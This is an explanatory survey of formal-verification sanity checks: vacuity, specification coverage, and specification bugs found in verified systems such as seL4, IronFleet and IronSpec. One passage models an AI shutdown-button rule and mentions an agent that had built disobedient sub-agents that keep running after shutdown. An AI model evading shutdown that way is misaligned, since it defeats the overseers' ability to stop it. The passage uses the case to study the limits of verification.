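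Two systems that behave identically should not get different verdicts. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore count a pass as vacuous only if the subformula has no effect in the system itself or in any behaviourally equivalent one. They call this bisimulation vacuity, after the technical term for that equivalence. It is the strictest of these definitions, since any pass that is vacuous under it is also vacuous under the others. In the worst case, detecting it takes time exponential in the size of the problem for the branching logic CTL and doubly exponential for its extension CTL*. But for formulas that use only "on all paths" operators, such as AG(req → AF grant), detecting a vacuous pass is no harder than ordinary model checking.

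Even the choice between checking one occurrence and checking all of them has no single right answer. In "p, and if q then p", the second p is idle if q is always false, but p as a whole is not. Armoni and colleagues concluded that a thorough tool should check both and let the user decide which warnings to ignore. More than a decade later, Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin (2015) wrote in *Semantic Vacuity* that there was still no universally accepted definition of vacuity. They objected that the existing definitions depend on how an engineer writes a formula, so two formulas with the same meaning can get different verdicts.

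An engineer checking an ordinary rule about requests and grants can ignore most of this. Armoni and colleagues proved that their definitions are equivalent to the syntactic one whenever all occurrences of a subformula have the same polarity, so the simple replacement test is correct in that case. The definitions can differ when a signal appears on both sides of an implication or inside an operator with no fixed polarity, such as "exclusive or". Industrial specification languages have many such operators.

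### Formulas that are vacuous in every system

All these checks need a system to run on. Sometimes engineers write the specification first and design the system afterwards, or let a tool generate the system from the specification. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008), in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, asked what vacuity could mean when the specification is all there is. They use the example

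G(busy → F grant) and G(¬busy → F grant)

A grant must eventually follow whether the signal "busy" is true or false, so the formula is equivalent to G F grant. A formula of this kind is inherently vacuous, because "busy" has no effect in any system.

They considered two definitions. Under the first, a formula is inherently vacuous if some subformula can take arbitrary values without changing the formula's meaning. The second requires only that every system that satisfies the formula does so vacuously, so the subformula that makes no difference can vary from system to system. They proved that the two definitions are equivalent, although the second looks looser. Suppose no single subformula can be varied freely in every system. Then for each subformula, there is a system that satisfies the formula and in which that subformula matters. These systems can be combined into one system with several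 starting states. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every subformula matters somewhere in it, so it satisfies the formula non-vacuously.

To test a subformula, a tool searches for a trace that satisfies the original formula but violates the version in which a free variable replaces the subformula. If no such trace exists, the two versions are equivalent. This test is in the same worst-case complexity class as the basic check of whether a formula is satisfiable.

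Faults like this do occur in practice. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block with a specification of 50 formulas. In one set of 17, nine were redundant, meaning that the remaining formulas already implied them. Several engineers may each write part of a specification without noticing how the parts interact. Beginners also make small logical slips. Asked to formalize "if the error signal comes on, it stays on forever", a novice might write

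G(error → (error U error))

where "p U q" means that q becomes true at some point and p holds until then. If the error signal is on now, "error U error" is already true, so the formula holds in every system, including one where the signal goes off again at the next step. G(error → G error) would have expressed the requirement.

For a system that reacts to inputs, whether a formula is inherently vacuous can depend on who controls which signal. Fisman and colleagues give a formula that is true if either every moment when "busy" is true is followed at some point by one with a grant and "busy" false, or grants keep coming forever. If the environment controls "busy", it can keep the signal on permanently, so no system can guarantee the first alternative, and the formula only requires that grants keep coming. If the system controls "busy", it can satisfy either alternative, and the formula is not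 inherently vacuous by the same test.

Fisman and colleagues also describe a looser check that can reveal when a specification is too weak. It looks for a stronger version that some system could still satisfy. Their example is a rule that each request must eventually lead to grant 1 or grant 2. The tool finds that a system could always give grant 1, or always give grant 2. The designer may not want either version, since each ignores one of the grants, but seeing them might help the designer realize that every request should receive both.

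Simplifying an inherently vacuous formula is not always right either. The engineer who wrote separate rules for busy and non-busy periods may plan to give them different deadlines later. Even so, it is useful to know that the specification currently treats both periods the same.

### Which warnings engineers want

Vacuity detection spread well beyond IBM and Intel. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) extended it to industrial languages that use regular expressions to describe patterns of events. *Timed Vacuity* extended it to the time limits in real-time specifications, and described vacuity detection as part of most industrial model-checking tools.

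*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that verification engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. It added that some definitions of vacuity require so much computation that a user may wait a long time for results that do not interest her. Ben-David had also co-written the 1997 paper, which said that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. Both claims can be true, because the 1997 method covered a limited class of formulas and later definitions flagged many more kinds of idle subformula.

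A vacuous pass can be harmless. Suppose a designer replaces the request circuit with one that grants access every third step, whether or not anyone has asked. The new circuit satisfies AG AF grant, so "req" has no effect on whether the original specification holds, and the specification passes vacuously. If the designer chose a fixed schedule on purpose, the vacuity warning is a nuisance.

Ben-David and colleagues proposed to report only temporal antecedent failure, which extends Beatty and Bryant's idea to triggers that unfold over several steps. Take the rule "if a request comes, and an acknowledgement comes at the next step, then data must arrive at the step after that":

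G(req → X(ack → X data))

In a faulty model, requests may occur regularly but never with an acknowledgement at the next step. A check that only looks for requests would find plenty of them, but the full trigger never occurs, so the requirement about data is never tested. The circuit with the fixed schedule would not set off this alarm, because requests do reach it.

The check also added negligibly to total run time in experiments by Ben-David and colleagues. To verify such a rule, a model checker typically builds an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the pattern has happened so far. Their method gets the vacuity information from the automaton built for the original property, so it doesn't need a separate run for each subformula. It also gives the engineer a reason for the vacuity. For example, if no run of the system takes the automaton past the request, the acknowledgement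 is the missing part of the pattern.

They report that, in their experience, temporal antecedent failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. This is the same kind of evidence as the 1997 claim and deserves the same caution. The narrower check also misses some real problems. Fisman and colleagues' redundant formulas would pass it as long as their triggers occurred, and so would a circuit that grants on a fixed schedule because someone forgot to connect the request line.

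## 1999 to 2015: example traces and specification coverage

A specification can pass every vacuity test and still constrain too little. Suppose the only rule for a circuit is that a grant must come one step after each request. If requests arrive and the circuit grants each one a step later, both halves of the rule matter, so the circuit does not satisfy the rule vacuously. But a circuit that also issues grants without requests would satisfy the rule too.

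In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman wrote that a successful proof and a vacuity check don't show how complete the specification is. They thought the designer had probably overlooked any behaviour missing from the specification, since designers often write the specification themselves.

Software testers address a similar problem with code coverage, the fraction of a program's statements that a set of tests runs. This measure does not carry over directly to model checking, because a model checker explores every reachable state whatever the property is, so the score would always be 100%. A useful measure has to count only the states where the property checks something.

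### Flipping a signal

Hoskote, Kam and colleagues proposed such a measure at Intel in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999). Hoskote's patent *Property coverage in formal verification*, filed the same year, gives the full definition. The engineer picks one signal to observe. A reachable state is covered if the property fails on a copy of the system in which that signal has the opposite value in that state and everything else stays the same. Coverage is the fraction of reachable states that are covered. With several properties, a state is covered if at least one of them covers it.

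Take the request circuit from the vacuity examples and add a fourth state, "release", between serving and idle. From idle the circuit can stay idle or move to waiting. After waiting it goes through serving and release, then back to idle. "Req" is true only in waiting and "grant" only in serving. The first rule is

AG(req → AX grant)

where AX means "at the next step, on every path". The observed signal is "grant". If grant is switched off in serving, the request in waiting goes unanswered and the rule fails, so serving is covered. Switching grant on in any other state breaks nothing, because the rule never forbids a grant. One state in four is covered, so the score is 25%.

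The three uncovered states suggest what is missing. As far as the rule is concerned, the circuit could leave grant on permanently. The engineer adds a second rule, that a grant lasts only one step:

AG(grant → AX ¬grant)

| State where grant is flipped | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| idle | holds | fails |
| waiting | holds | fails |
| serving | fails | holds |
| release | holds | fails |

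An extra grant in idle breaks the second rule because the circuit can stay in idle for two steps, giving two grants in a row. An extra grant in waiting or release also gives two in a row, because waiting comes just before the grant in serving and release comes just after it. Together the rules cover all four states, so the score is 100%.

However, neither rule forbids unrequested grants. Suppose a later version of the circuit has a fifth state, "stray", which it can enter from idle and which leads back to idle. Grant is on in stray although nobody has made a request, and both rules still hold. Coverage drops to 80%, because switching grant off in stray breaks neither rule, but the engineer sees the drop only if she measures coverage again. A coverage score describes a specification together with one particular system, so it can go out of date when the system changes.

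### What Intel's engineers found

Hoskote reports results for three circuits from a microprocessor design. One was a buffer that stores incoming entries with high or low priority. Five properties about the number of low-priority entries covered 99.98% of the states but missed the case where low-priority entries arrive while the buffer is empty. Engineers wrote a property for this case, and its failure exposed a bug in the design.

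Another circuit was a circular queue with a "wrap bit" that toggles whenever the read or write position passes the end and returns to the start. Five properties covered 60% of the states for this bit, and adding three more still left some states uncovered. The engineers had the tool print input sequences leading to uncovered states and found that no property checked the wrap bit when the write position wrapped around during a stall. Adding one more property raised coverage to 100%, and Hoskote mentions no bug there. For the third circuit, a pipeline, coverage rose from 74% to 100%.

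The inventor chose these three circuits as examples for a patent, and they are too few to show how often the method finds bugs. They do show that the coverage percentage is a poor guide to how serious a gap is. The bug was in the uncovered 0.02%, and the list of uncovered states was more useful than the percentage.

Measuring coverage took about as long as verification. For the low-priority entries, verification took 61 seconds and coverage 71. Hoskote's algorithm computes the covered states directly, whereas a naive method would rerun the model checker for every state. The algorithm handles only a restricted class of formulas.

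The definition needed an adjustment for some properties. One example is "p holds until q becomes true", on a trace where p is always true and q becomes true at the third step and stays true. If q is made false at only the third step, the property still holds, because p is true at that step and q is true at the fourth. The property also holds if q is changed at any other single step, so coverage is zero even though the property is partly about q. Hoskote therefore rewrites the formula before measuring coverage, so that the state where q first becomes true counts as covered.

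In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi found some effects of the rewriting counterintuitive. Two formulas with the same meaning can get different coverage scores. The formula q → q is true of every system, yet it is scored as covering every state in which q is true. They accepted that coverage can be defined in many ways and that there may be no best definition.

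Their main objection was that the measure did not separate the system from its environment. If the environment controls the request line, flipping "req" makes no sense because the circuit must handle both values, so only signals the system controls should count. They also proposed a coarser test, which fixes a signal at 0 or 1 everywhere instead of flipping it in one state. In the four-state circuit, a grant signal stuck at 0 violates the first rule and one stuck at 1 violates the second, so the specification passes this test too.

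Coverage can vary widely with the choice of signal. A sample report from a model checker, LIP6's *check result*, lists coverage for a traffic-light controller where a farm road meets a highway. Coverage is 50% for the farm light, 30% for the highway light and 0% for the state of the timer.

### Comparing the system with everything the specification allows

Also in 1999, Sagi Katz, Orna Grumberg and Danny Geist published a method that does not change the system at all. Katz's thesis *Techniques for increasing Coverage of Formal Verification* explains it in detail. From the specification, a tool builds a tableau, which is the most permissive system that satisfies it. Any system that meets the specification can be matched, step for step, with some part of the tableau. The tool then looks for four kinds of mismatch:

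- a starting state of the tableau that matches no starting state of the system
- a state of the tableau that matches no state of the system
- a step between two tableau states that the system cannot take between matching states
- a single tableau state that matches several states of the system

If none of the first three mismatches occurs, the system can do everything the specification allows. Because it passed verification, it can do nothing else. The two are therefore behaviourally equivalent, and Katz calls the specification complete for that system. The last mismatch suggests that the system has redundant states or that the specification lacks detail.

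This comparison would catch the missing rule in the four-state circuit, where flipping gave a score of 100%. A system that obeys only the two rules can go from a state with no request straight to a grant. The tool reports this step because the circuit cannot take it. The engineer can then add AG(¬req → AX ¬grant), which also rules out the stray state.

Katz tested the method on an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two users. Each user has a request line and an acknowledgement line, and the arbiter must never acknowledge both users at once. If both request the resource together, they take turns. The full specification was complete. Katz then deleted the rule against double acknowledgements and altered the circuit so that it could break it. The altered circuit passed, but the tool reported a state allowed by the specification in which the first user was requesting and both acknowledgements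 were on. The circuit could not reach that state because it blocked the first request line whenever both acknowledgements were on. The double acknowledgement in the reported state still revealed the missing rule, and the circuit failed once the rule was restored.

The method also finds gaps in the environment. In another test, Katz broke the mechanism for taking turns and fixed the first user's request line at zero. The two users could then never make requests at the same time, so the broken circuit passed even the complete specification. The comparison reported that the system was missing the states in which the first user makes a request. A vacuity check looks for the same problem, a stuck request line, but one formula at a time.

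An engineer cannot tell from a mismatch report alone whether the specification is too weak or the circuit lacks something it should do. The tableau can also be impractically large. A standard construction would have given 2¹⁵ (32,768) states for the arbiter's specification. Katz reduced this to 20 by leaving out whatever was not in the specification.

Chockler and colleagues thought the approach was too strict. A system passes only if it is equivalent to the tableau, but they wanted specifications to be "much more abstract than their implementations". If a rule allows a grant after one or two steps and the circuit always takes one, the tool reports the two-step delay as missing, even if the specification's author allowed it deliberately. Katz answered that the engineer can choose which signals to compare and treat unmentioned values as "don't care". Fisman and colleagues described a trade-off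 between how abstract a specification is and how much detail it gives about the system. No coverage tool can settle that trade-off, because it depends on how much freedom the author meant to leave.

### Changing the formula or changing the system

Vacuity and coverage turn out to be two uses of the same idea. A mutation is a small deliberate change, made to see whether the verification result changes too. Ball and Kupferman put the two side by side:

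| Check | What changes | Warning if the proof still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | the specification, made harder to satisfy | part of the specification has no effect |
| Coverage | the system | the specification does not constrain part of the system |

A specification can pass the vacuity check and fail the coverage check, or the reverse, and Katz calls the two checks orthogonal. In the four-state circuit, the first rule alone is not vacuous but covers only one state. The first two rules together cover all four. Adding a third rule about what happens when a request and a grant coincide leaves coverage at 100%, but that rule holds vacuously because requests and grants never coincide in this circuit.

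Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, had already argued that the same analysis can deal with vacuity and with missing properties. Ball and Kupferman took the idea back to testing, calling a set of tests vacuous if it would also pass a stricter specification. Tests of a sorting program might run every line without ever using the part of the specification that deals with repeated numbers. Code coverage would not reveal this, because the neglected part is in the specification. Similar mutation tools now exist for programs verified in Dafny.

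Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008), in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, pointed out that hardware faults can also be treated as mutations. A circuit with a spare component that takes over when another breaks should still satisfy its specification after the fault. A surviving mutation may therefore reflect intended redundancy rather than a missing requirement, and the tool cannot distinguish between them.

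### Asking for an example

Engineers can also check a specification by asking for an example of something it allows. Alloy, a specification language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a command for this. Its "check" command searches for a counterexample to a claim, and its "run" command searches for an instance, a concrete situation that satisfies a given condition. Both search only up to a size that the user sets. Here is a small specification of who manages whom:

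```
sig Person { manager: one Person }
fact { no p: Person | p in p.^manager }

check { all p: Person | p.manager.manager = p } for 4
run { some Person } for 4
```

The first line gives every person exactly one manager. The second forbids anyone from being their own manager, directly or through a chain of other managers. The claim after "check", that everyone is their manager's manager, is absurd. Alloy still finds no counterexample, because it finds no situation with at least one person in it, as the "run" command shows.

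Raising the limit would not help. Everyone has a manager, so the chain of managers starting from any person never ends. With finitely many people, it must eventually return to someone already on it, which the rules forbid. The rules therefore allow only an empty organization, where every claim about all people is true. Changing "one" to "lone", Alloy's word for "at most one", allows someone at the top with no manager. The "run" command then finds an instance, and "check" finds a counterexample to the absurd claim.

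In TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, an engineer describes a system by its starting states and a set of actions, each with a condition for when it can happen. The model checker TLC can report how many states each action produced. For the request circuit with the stuck line, the "make a request" action would have a count of zero. This kind of coverage differs from Hoskote's because it measures which parts of the model TLC has explored, regardless of which property the engineer is checking. The circuit with stray grants could have a high count for every action even if its specification had no rules.

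Asking TLC for an example takes a small trick. A TLA+ property describes what must be true of every run, so it cannot directly state that some run contains a grant. *Proving Possibility Properties* notes that in formalisms of this kind it is not obvious how to prove that something is possible. The engineer can instead assert the opposite of what she wants to see, in this case

G ¬grant

and hope that the check fails. For the working circuit, TLC reports an error and prints the trace idle, waiting, serving, which is the example she wanted. If TLC finds no error after exploring every reachable state, no grant can ever happen in the model. Interesting witnesses come from failed checks in the same way.

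The trick works for any event an engineer can describe. She might assert that the circuit never issues two grants, or that no request comes straight after a grant, and read the traces that come back. A trace can reveal a mistake she had not thought to look for, such as a grant with no request before it. But one trace proves only that the event can happen at least once, not that it remains possible at every point, which is the stronger property AG(EF grant).

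### TLA+ at Amazon

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, published in 2015 by Chris Newcombe and colleagues, describes how Amazon engineers had used TLA+ since 2011 on the designs of large services, including the storage service S3 and the database DynamoDB. In DynamoDB, the model checker TLC found a bug that could lose data, and the shortest trace leading to it had 35 steps. Human reviewers are unlikely to find a sequence that long by imagining what might go wrong.

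Newcombe and colleagues wrote that TLA+ had changed how they approached a design. They used to list possible failures and work out a response to each. With TLA+, they began by writing down what needed to go right, as properties. That list can still be incomplete, which leaves the specification too weak to catch some bugs. They reported that model checking had missed a liveness bug, a failure to make progress, in one data structure in an internal lock manager because they had not checked any liveness property.

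The article is a favourable account by people who had promoted the method inside the company, and it has no comparison group. It does not count faulty specifications either, so it cannot show how many other properties were missing. The article also acknowledges that the company had no proof that the running code matched the verified designs, and no practical way to model the sustained slowdowns that can emerge when many parts of a large system interact.

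### What a full score leaves out

All of these checks work inside a model. Katz shows that a complete specification may cover little. He took the arbiter for two users and observed only the first user's request and acknowledgement lines. A specification with three requirements was complete for those two signals. It did not mention the second user, so it could not require the arbiter to avoid acknowledging both users at once. The tool did not report this omission because the second user's lines were not observed.

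Omitting a requirement about something that is not in the model does not lower the coverage score either. The blog post *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* lists three assumptions behind any claim that a verified program is correct. One is that the model captures every effect that real-world events have on the program. Coverage tools cannot test this assumption because they check only states in the model. For example, a model of the Thule radar without the moon has no moonrise state, so a coverage tool cannot report that the specification fails to cover moonrise.

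The coverage papers do not discuss AI agents, but the stop-button rule, G(press → F off), shows both the measure's use and its limit. In a three-state model, the agent works until someone presses the button, spends one step in a "pressed" state, and then stops for good. "Off" is true only in the stopped state. Flipping its value there breaks the rule, but flipping it in either of the other states does not, so the rule covers one of the three states.

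The working state is uncovered because of a real omission in the rule, which allows the agent to be off before anyone presses the button. A second rule, that the agent stays on until someone presses the button, covers that state. In the pressed state, it may not matter whether the agent is already off. Hoskote's tool lets the user mark such a state as "don't care" and exclude it, which brings the score to 100%. Carey and Everitt were concerned about an agent that had earlier built other, disobedient agents. This model contains only one agent, so the specification scores 100% even if the others keep running.

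## 2009 to 2025: specification bugs counted in verified systems

Vacuity and coverage checks can show that a particular specification is faulty, but not how many such faults remain in verified systems. A few research teams have tried to count them. Their samples are small, and each team counted something different, so the numbers are hard to combine.

### seL4 and CompCert

In 2009 a team at the Australian research organization NICTA finished proving that the C code of the seL4 kernel meets its specification. The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract is 4,900 lines of logic that give the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel. The second is a more detailed design that adds data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself, which is 8,700 lines long. The team proved that the C code does only what the design allows, and that the design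 allows only what the abstract specification allows.

Slides from NICTA (2009) list 460 bugs under the heading of verification, with 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The C figure probably includes 16 defects that testing and early use had already found. The team changed the abstract specification about 300 times while proving the design correct. Roughly half of the changes at this stage fixed real mistakes, such as a missing check on what a program passes to the kernel, and the rest made the proof easier. While working on the C code, the team also added 34 practical limits to the specifications, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers, because kernel users needed to know about them.

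By this count, a third of the bugs were in the specification. The proof exposed these bugs because two descriptions of the kernel disagreed, and the team fixed them before the proof was complete. The proof could not expose a mistake that both descriptions shared. The figure of 150 shows how rough a first specification can be, even when experts write it, but it is little help in estimating how many faults remain in the finished one.

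CompCert, a C compiler, was the first finished verified system to get a thorough independent test. In a study published in 2011, researchers generated random C programs, compiled them with 11 compilers and looked for wrong results and crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2011 study found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of those 11 came from an unverified part of the compiler.

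Goldweber and colleagues attribute two others to underspecification. In both, CompCert produced instructions such as one that reserves 44,432 bytes of memory but stores the number in a 16-bit field, which holds only values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor put no limit on the number. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject a number that didn't fit. It did, so no faulty program resulted. The theorem about CompCert stated the right property but relied on a wrong model of the processor.

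The testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert. They found no bugs in its verified optimizer, although they had found optimizer bugs in every other compiler they tested.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one fails. The researchers read the code and documentation, fed the systems duplicated packets and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none, but they found 16 bugs in other parts of the systems.

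| System | Purpose | Bugs in specifications | Bugs in verification tools | Bugs in connecting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | runs the same program on several servers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | runs the same program on several servers | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | stores values under names | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nobody had verified the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a client could put a line break inside a request, and the server would read the request as two commands.

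One of the tool bugs could have made a proof worthless. If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool missed the error message and reported success, even for a program that asserted "false". The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it was incompatible with its libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 reports concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* ask whether the verified parts could contain bugs that the researchers missed, and answer, "Maybe, we just don't know".

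### Duplicate requests in IronFleet

Suppose a client asks IronFleet to add 1 to a counter, and the network loses the reply. The client can't tell whether the server has carried out the request, so it resends it. The counter should still go up by only 1. This guarantee is called "exactly-once semantics", and systems usually provide it by numbering each client's requests so that the servers can recognize repeats.

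IronFleet's code removed duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the removal by changing seven lines of code, and the proof still passed. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of a counter program and proved that, after a single operation, the counter could have any value. This is a putative theorem of the kind Rushby recommended, except that it states an undesirable property.

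The developers did not accept that this was a bug. IronFleet's theorem stated that the system was linearizable, meaning that operations appear to happen one at a time, each at some moment between its request and its reply. The developers said that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include exactly-once semantics, and that the program running on top of IronFleet could remove duplicates. They also said they had known that the specification omitted exactly-once semantics. They responded to the report by adding a comment to the source code.

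Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because applications generally expect this guarantee from such a library and can give wrong results without it. They argued that two readings of "linearizability" are enough to cause mistakes, and admitted that the gap had not been obvious to them at first. The MIT notes classify the case as "specification ambiguity".

The developers' objection is reasonable, since their theorem is true and they knew its limits. But someone who built a payment service on IronFleet and trusted the specification would have no guarantee that the service charged each customer only once. Manos Kapritsos, one of IronFleet's creators, later co-wrote the IronSpec paper with Goldweber. That paper says two of the 16 bugs were in specifications and does not mention the objection.

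### An assertion that could not fail

Chapar promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. One of its example programs has a client upload a photo and then publish a post about it. A second client runs this check, simplified here:

```
post := get(Post)
if post = "Uploaded" then
    photo := get(Photo)
    assert post ≠ ""
```

The last line should have tested `photo`. As written, it runs only when `post` is "Uploaded", so `post` can't be empty and the assertion always holds. A store that showed the post and lost the photo would pass. The check is vacuous because the photo's value doesn't affect the result, and no other assertion in the program checked for a lost photo. The developers accepted the correction, which replaced one variable name.

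Chapar's mistake was in a test program, outside the theorem about the server. So only one of the two specification bugs in the study concerns a system's main theorem, and that system's developers dispute it. Neither bug made the existing servers give wrong results, but either could have let a faulty later version pass.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. To find gaps like IronFleet's, it disables random pieces of code and checks whether the proof still passes. It took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to reproduce the effect of the seven-line patch. The toolkit does not detect the faulty assertion in Chapar.

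### Notional Finance

In January 2022 the cryptocurrency lending service Notional Finance found a vulnerability in one of its smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The flaw allowed someone to spend the same funds twice. The contract was already in use, and engineers had formally verified it.

According to Goldweber and colleagues, part of the specification was vacuous, which made the specification too weak to rule out the faulty code, and manual inspection had missed the problem. They cite a post-mortem from the same month whose title gives the cause as "a tautological invariant". An invariant is a condition that should always hold, and a tautological one, such as "if the balance is above 100, it is above 0", holds whatever the program does.

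Here both the code and the specification were wrong, whereas in IronFleet the code did more than the specification required. Fonseca and colleagues had argued in 2017 that a verified component can fail only if developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier that hides it. They gave this as a reason they had found no protocol bugs. But the two mistakes need not be independent, since a developer who forgets a case in the specification may well forget it in the code too.

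Goldweber and colleagues write that the Notional bug led Certora, which makes a verifier for smart contracts, to look for ways to bring testing into verification. Certora's *Gambit* makes small changes to a contract's code, and a companion tool checks each changed version against the original specification and reports which changes each rule caught. A tautological rule would catch none, because it holds for every version of the code. Certora notes that a change can also go uncaught because it is harmless or affects code that the verification doesn't cover.

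### IronSpec's flags and small proofs

In July 2024 Goldweber and colleagues published IronSpec, a set of tools and methods for testing specifications written in Dafny. They tried it on 14 specifications. Six were their own, with bugs added on purpose, and two were small faulty examples from earlier research. The remaining six came from open-source verified systems, and each had at least one bug.

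| System | Bugs | A fault in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logic problems | 2 | allows the solver to ignore the problem it receives |
| A formal version of the Ethereum 2.0 rules | 1 | leaves parts of a result unconstrained |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | allows encryption to return a zero byte for every message |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on new blocks in a blockchain | 3 | allows attackers to forge approvals |
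| Distributed Validator, a protocol for sharing an Ethereum node's duties among several machines | 1 | leaves open which votes an attacker can create |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | allows some operations to return an error every time |

The developers of the systems confirmed all ten bugs. Those of daisy-nfsd had already known about theirs.

Half of the bugs came to light through an automatic sanity checker. It reads the text of a specification without running a verifier, and it raises four kinds of flag:

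| Severity | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | no postcondition depends on any of the input |
| High | no postcondition constrains any of the output |
| Medium | the postconditions constrain only part of the output |
| Low | the postconditions depend on only part of the input |

The sorting specification that only requires ordering raises a high flag because its postcondition never mentions the input. One of the TrueSat bugs raised the same flag, since the code that builds a logical formula could have ignored its input and still passed. The other four bugs raised medium flags, and the testers confirmed each in less than an hour.

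The two AWS bugs concern the library's main functions, Encrypt and Decrypt. Each function returns a record with many fields, but the postconditions covered only some of them. The smaller internal functions had more detailed requirements, but these did not carry over to the top level. A program would therefore have met the specification even if its Encrypt function returned a single zero byte for every message, or its Decrypt function did so for every encrypted message. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

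Flags detect only common patterns, so IronSpec also has a method for writing small proofs about chosen inputs and outputs:

- A usefulness proof shows that the preconditions accept a valid input.
- A correctness proof shows that the postconditions reject a wrong output.
- A provability proof shows that the preconditions reject an invalid input, or that the postconditions accept a right output.
- A counterexample proof shows that the specification gives the wrong verdict on a particular case.

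For the ordering-only specification, a tester might try to prove that it rejects [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500]. Dafny fails to prove this, but that could just mean the proof needs more hints, since no verifier can settle every question automatically. The tester therefore tries to prove the opposite, that the specification accepts [42, 500]. Dafny succeeds, which confirms that the specification has a bug.

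Goldweber and colleagues wrote specifications with deliberate bugs and tested them with 70 of these proofs, which together exposed every bug. Only 21 of the proofs needed extra proof steps, averaging 1.7 lines each. The tester still has to choose cases that expose bugs. Of 21 proofs about sorting, two were so easy that every faulty specification passed them.

### Three errors that hid each other

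QBFT lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. They approve a block with signatures called commit seals. The specification includes a model of what an attacker can do, and the testers found three mistakes in that model and a related function.

The model let an attacker copy commit seals from only some kinds of message, although a real attacker could copy them from any message it received. It also let an attacker propose a block with honest computers' seals that it had never received, which amounts to forging their signatures. The function that creates new blocks had no rule about seals, so even an honest computer could send out a new block already carrying a full set of approvals.

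When the testers removed the limit on copying, the proof of the whole system failed. They then constructed a run that violated the safety property, and the developers confirmed it. The original proof had succeeded only because the limit on copying kept the other mistakes from causing a violation. Correcting one error in a specification can thus make a system look less safe, even though its code hasn't changed.

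The limit on copying is a scope error. The QBFT proof addressed the right property, that honest computers agree on the chain, but it covered only attackers weaker than real ones.

### Mutating specifications

IronSpec also makes small changes to a specification, for example replacing ≤ with <, and checks whether the existing program and proof still pass. If they do, and the changed version is stricter, then the original allows behaviour that the program never shows. Each changed postcondition has to get through three filters:

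1. IronSpec discards the change if every behaviour that meets the original specification also meets the changed one. The program would pass such a version anyway, so the result would tell the tester nothing new.
2. It discards changes that make the specification vacuous. In a specification that describes a system's steps, for instance, a change may make a step impossible, so that the proof has nothing left to check there.
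3. It runs the complete proof again with the changed specification, and keeps only the changes for which the proof succeeds.

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires ascending order and the same elements as the input, and IronSpec replaces ≤ with <. The changed specification passes the first filter because it is stricter, forbidding repeats, and the second because lists without repeats can still satisfy it. A correct program sorts [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2], which violates the changed specification, so the proof fails and IronSpec discards the change. If the original specification requires only ascending order and the program always returns the empty list, the program also meets the changed specification. The proof then succeeds, and the tester can see from the surviving change that something is wrong.

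For preconditions, IronSpec reverses the first filter and looks for looser versions, since a looser precondition requires the program to handle more inputs. It also sorts the surviving changes by strictness and shows the tester only the strictest in each group.

Unlike a vacuity test, this method can reveal a part of a specification that matters but demands too little.

Across all 14 specifications, the testers examined 61 surviving changes and judged 13 to be false alarms, meaning that the looser behaviour was intended. Mutation gave the first hint of the bugs in daisy-nfsd and Distributed Validator. For the two blockchain protocols, the surviving changes all concerned the network or the attacker, and none concerned the main safety property. Some showed that the QBFT proof would still pass with no attacker. The testers counted these as false alarms, because a proof that covers an attacker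 with many options also covers one with fewer. But the result made them wonder whether the model of the attacker was too narrow, and they found that it was.

The method is slow for large systems because the last filter repeats the entire proof. For one part of the Distributed Validator specification, it took 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

### Mutating code

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) changes the program and keeps the specification fixed, as coverage checks do. The paper describes 32 kinds of change, such as swapping two statements or deleting a branch. Ten came from the paper's own study of 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects.

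They applied the tool to 794 Dafny programs and produced 112,810 changed versions. On average, a program's specification caught 79% of the changes that gave a clear result. Of the 31,515 changed programs that passed verification, 13,156 had the change in a method or function with a postcondition. That was too many to check by hand, so they chose 24 files at random and examined all 284 such changes in them, which took one person eight hours.

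Of these, 157 made no difference to what the program does, and another 50 gave no clear answer. The remaining 77 led to five weak specifications. One was for a search tree's insert function and did not require it to insert anything. The other four came from programs that language models had written for an earlier study, so Amaral and colleagues use the term loosely when they call all five "real-world". Other researchers had already found three of those four. A later version, *MutDafny* (2026), makes 40 kinds of change and reports the same five weak specifications.

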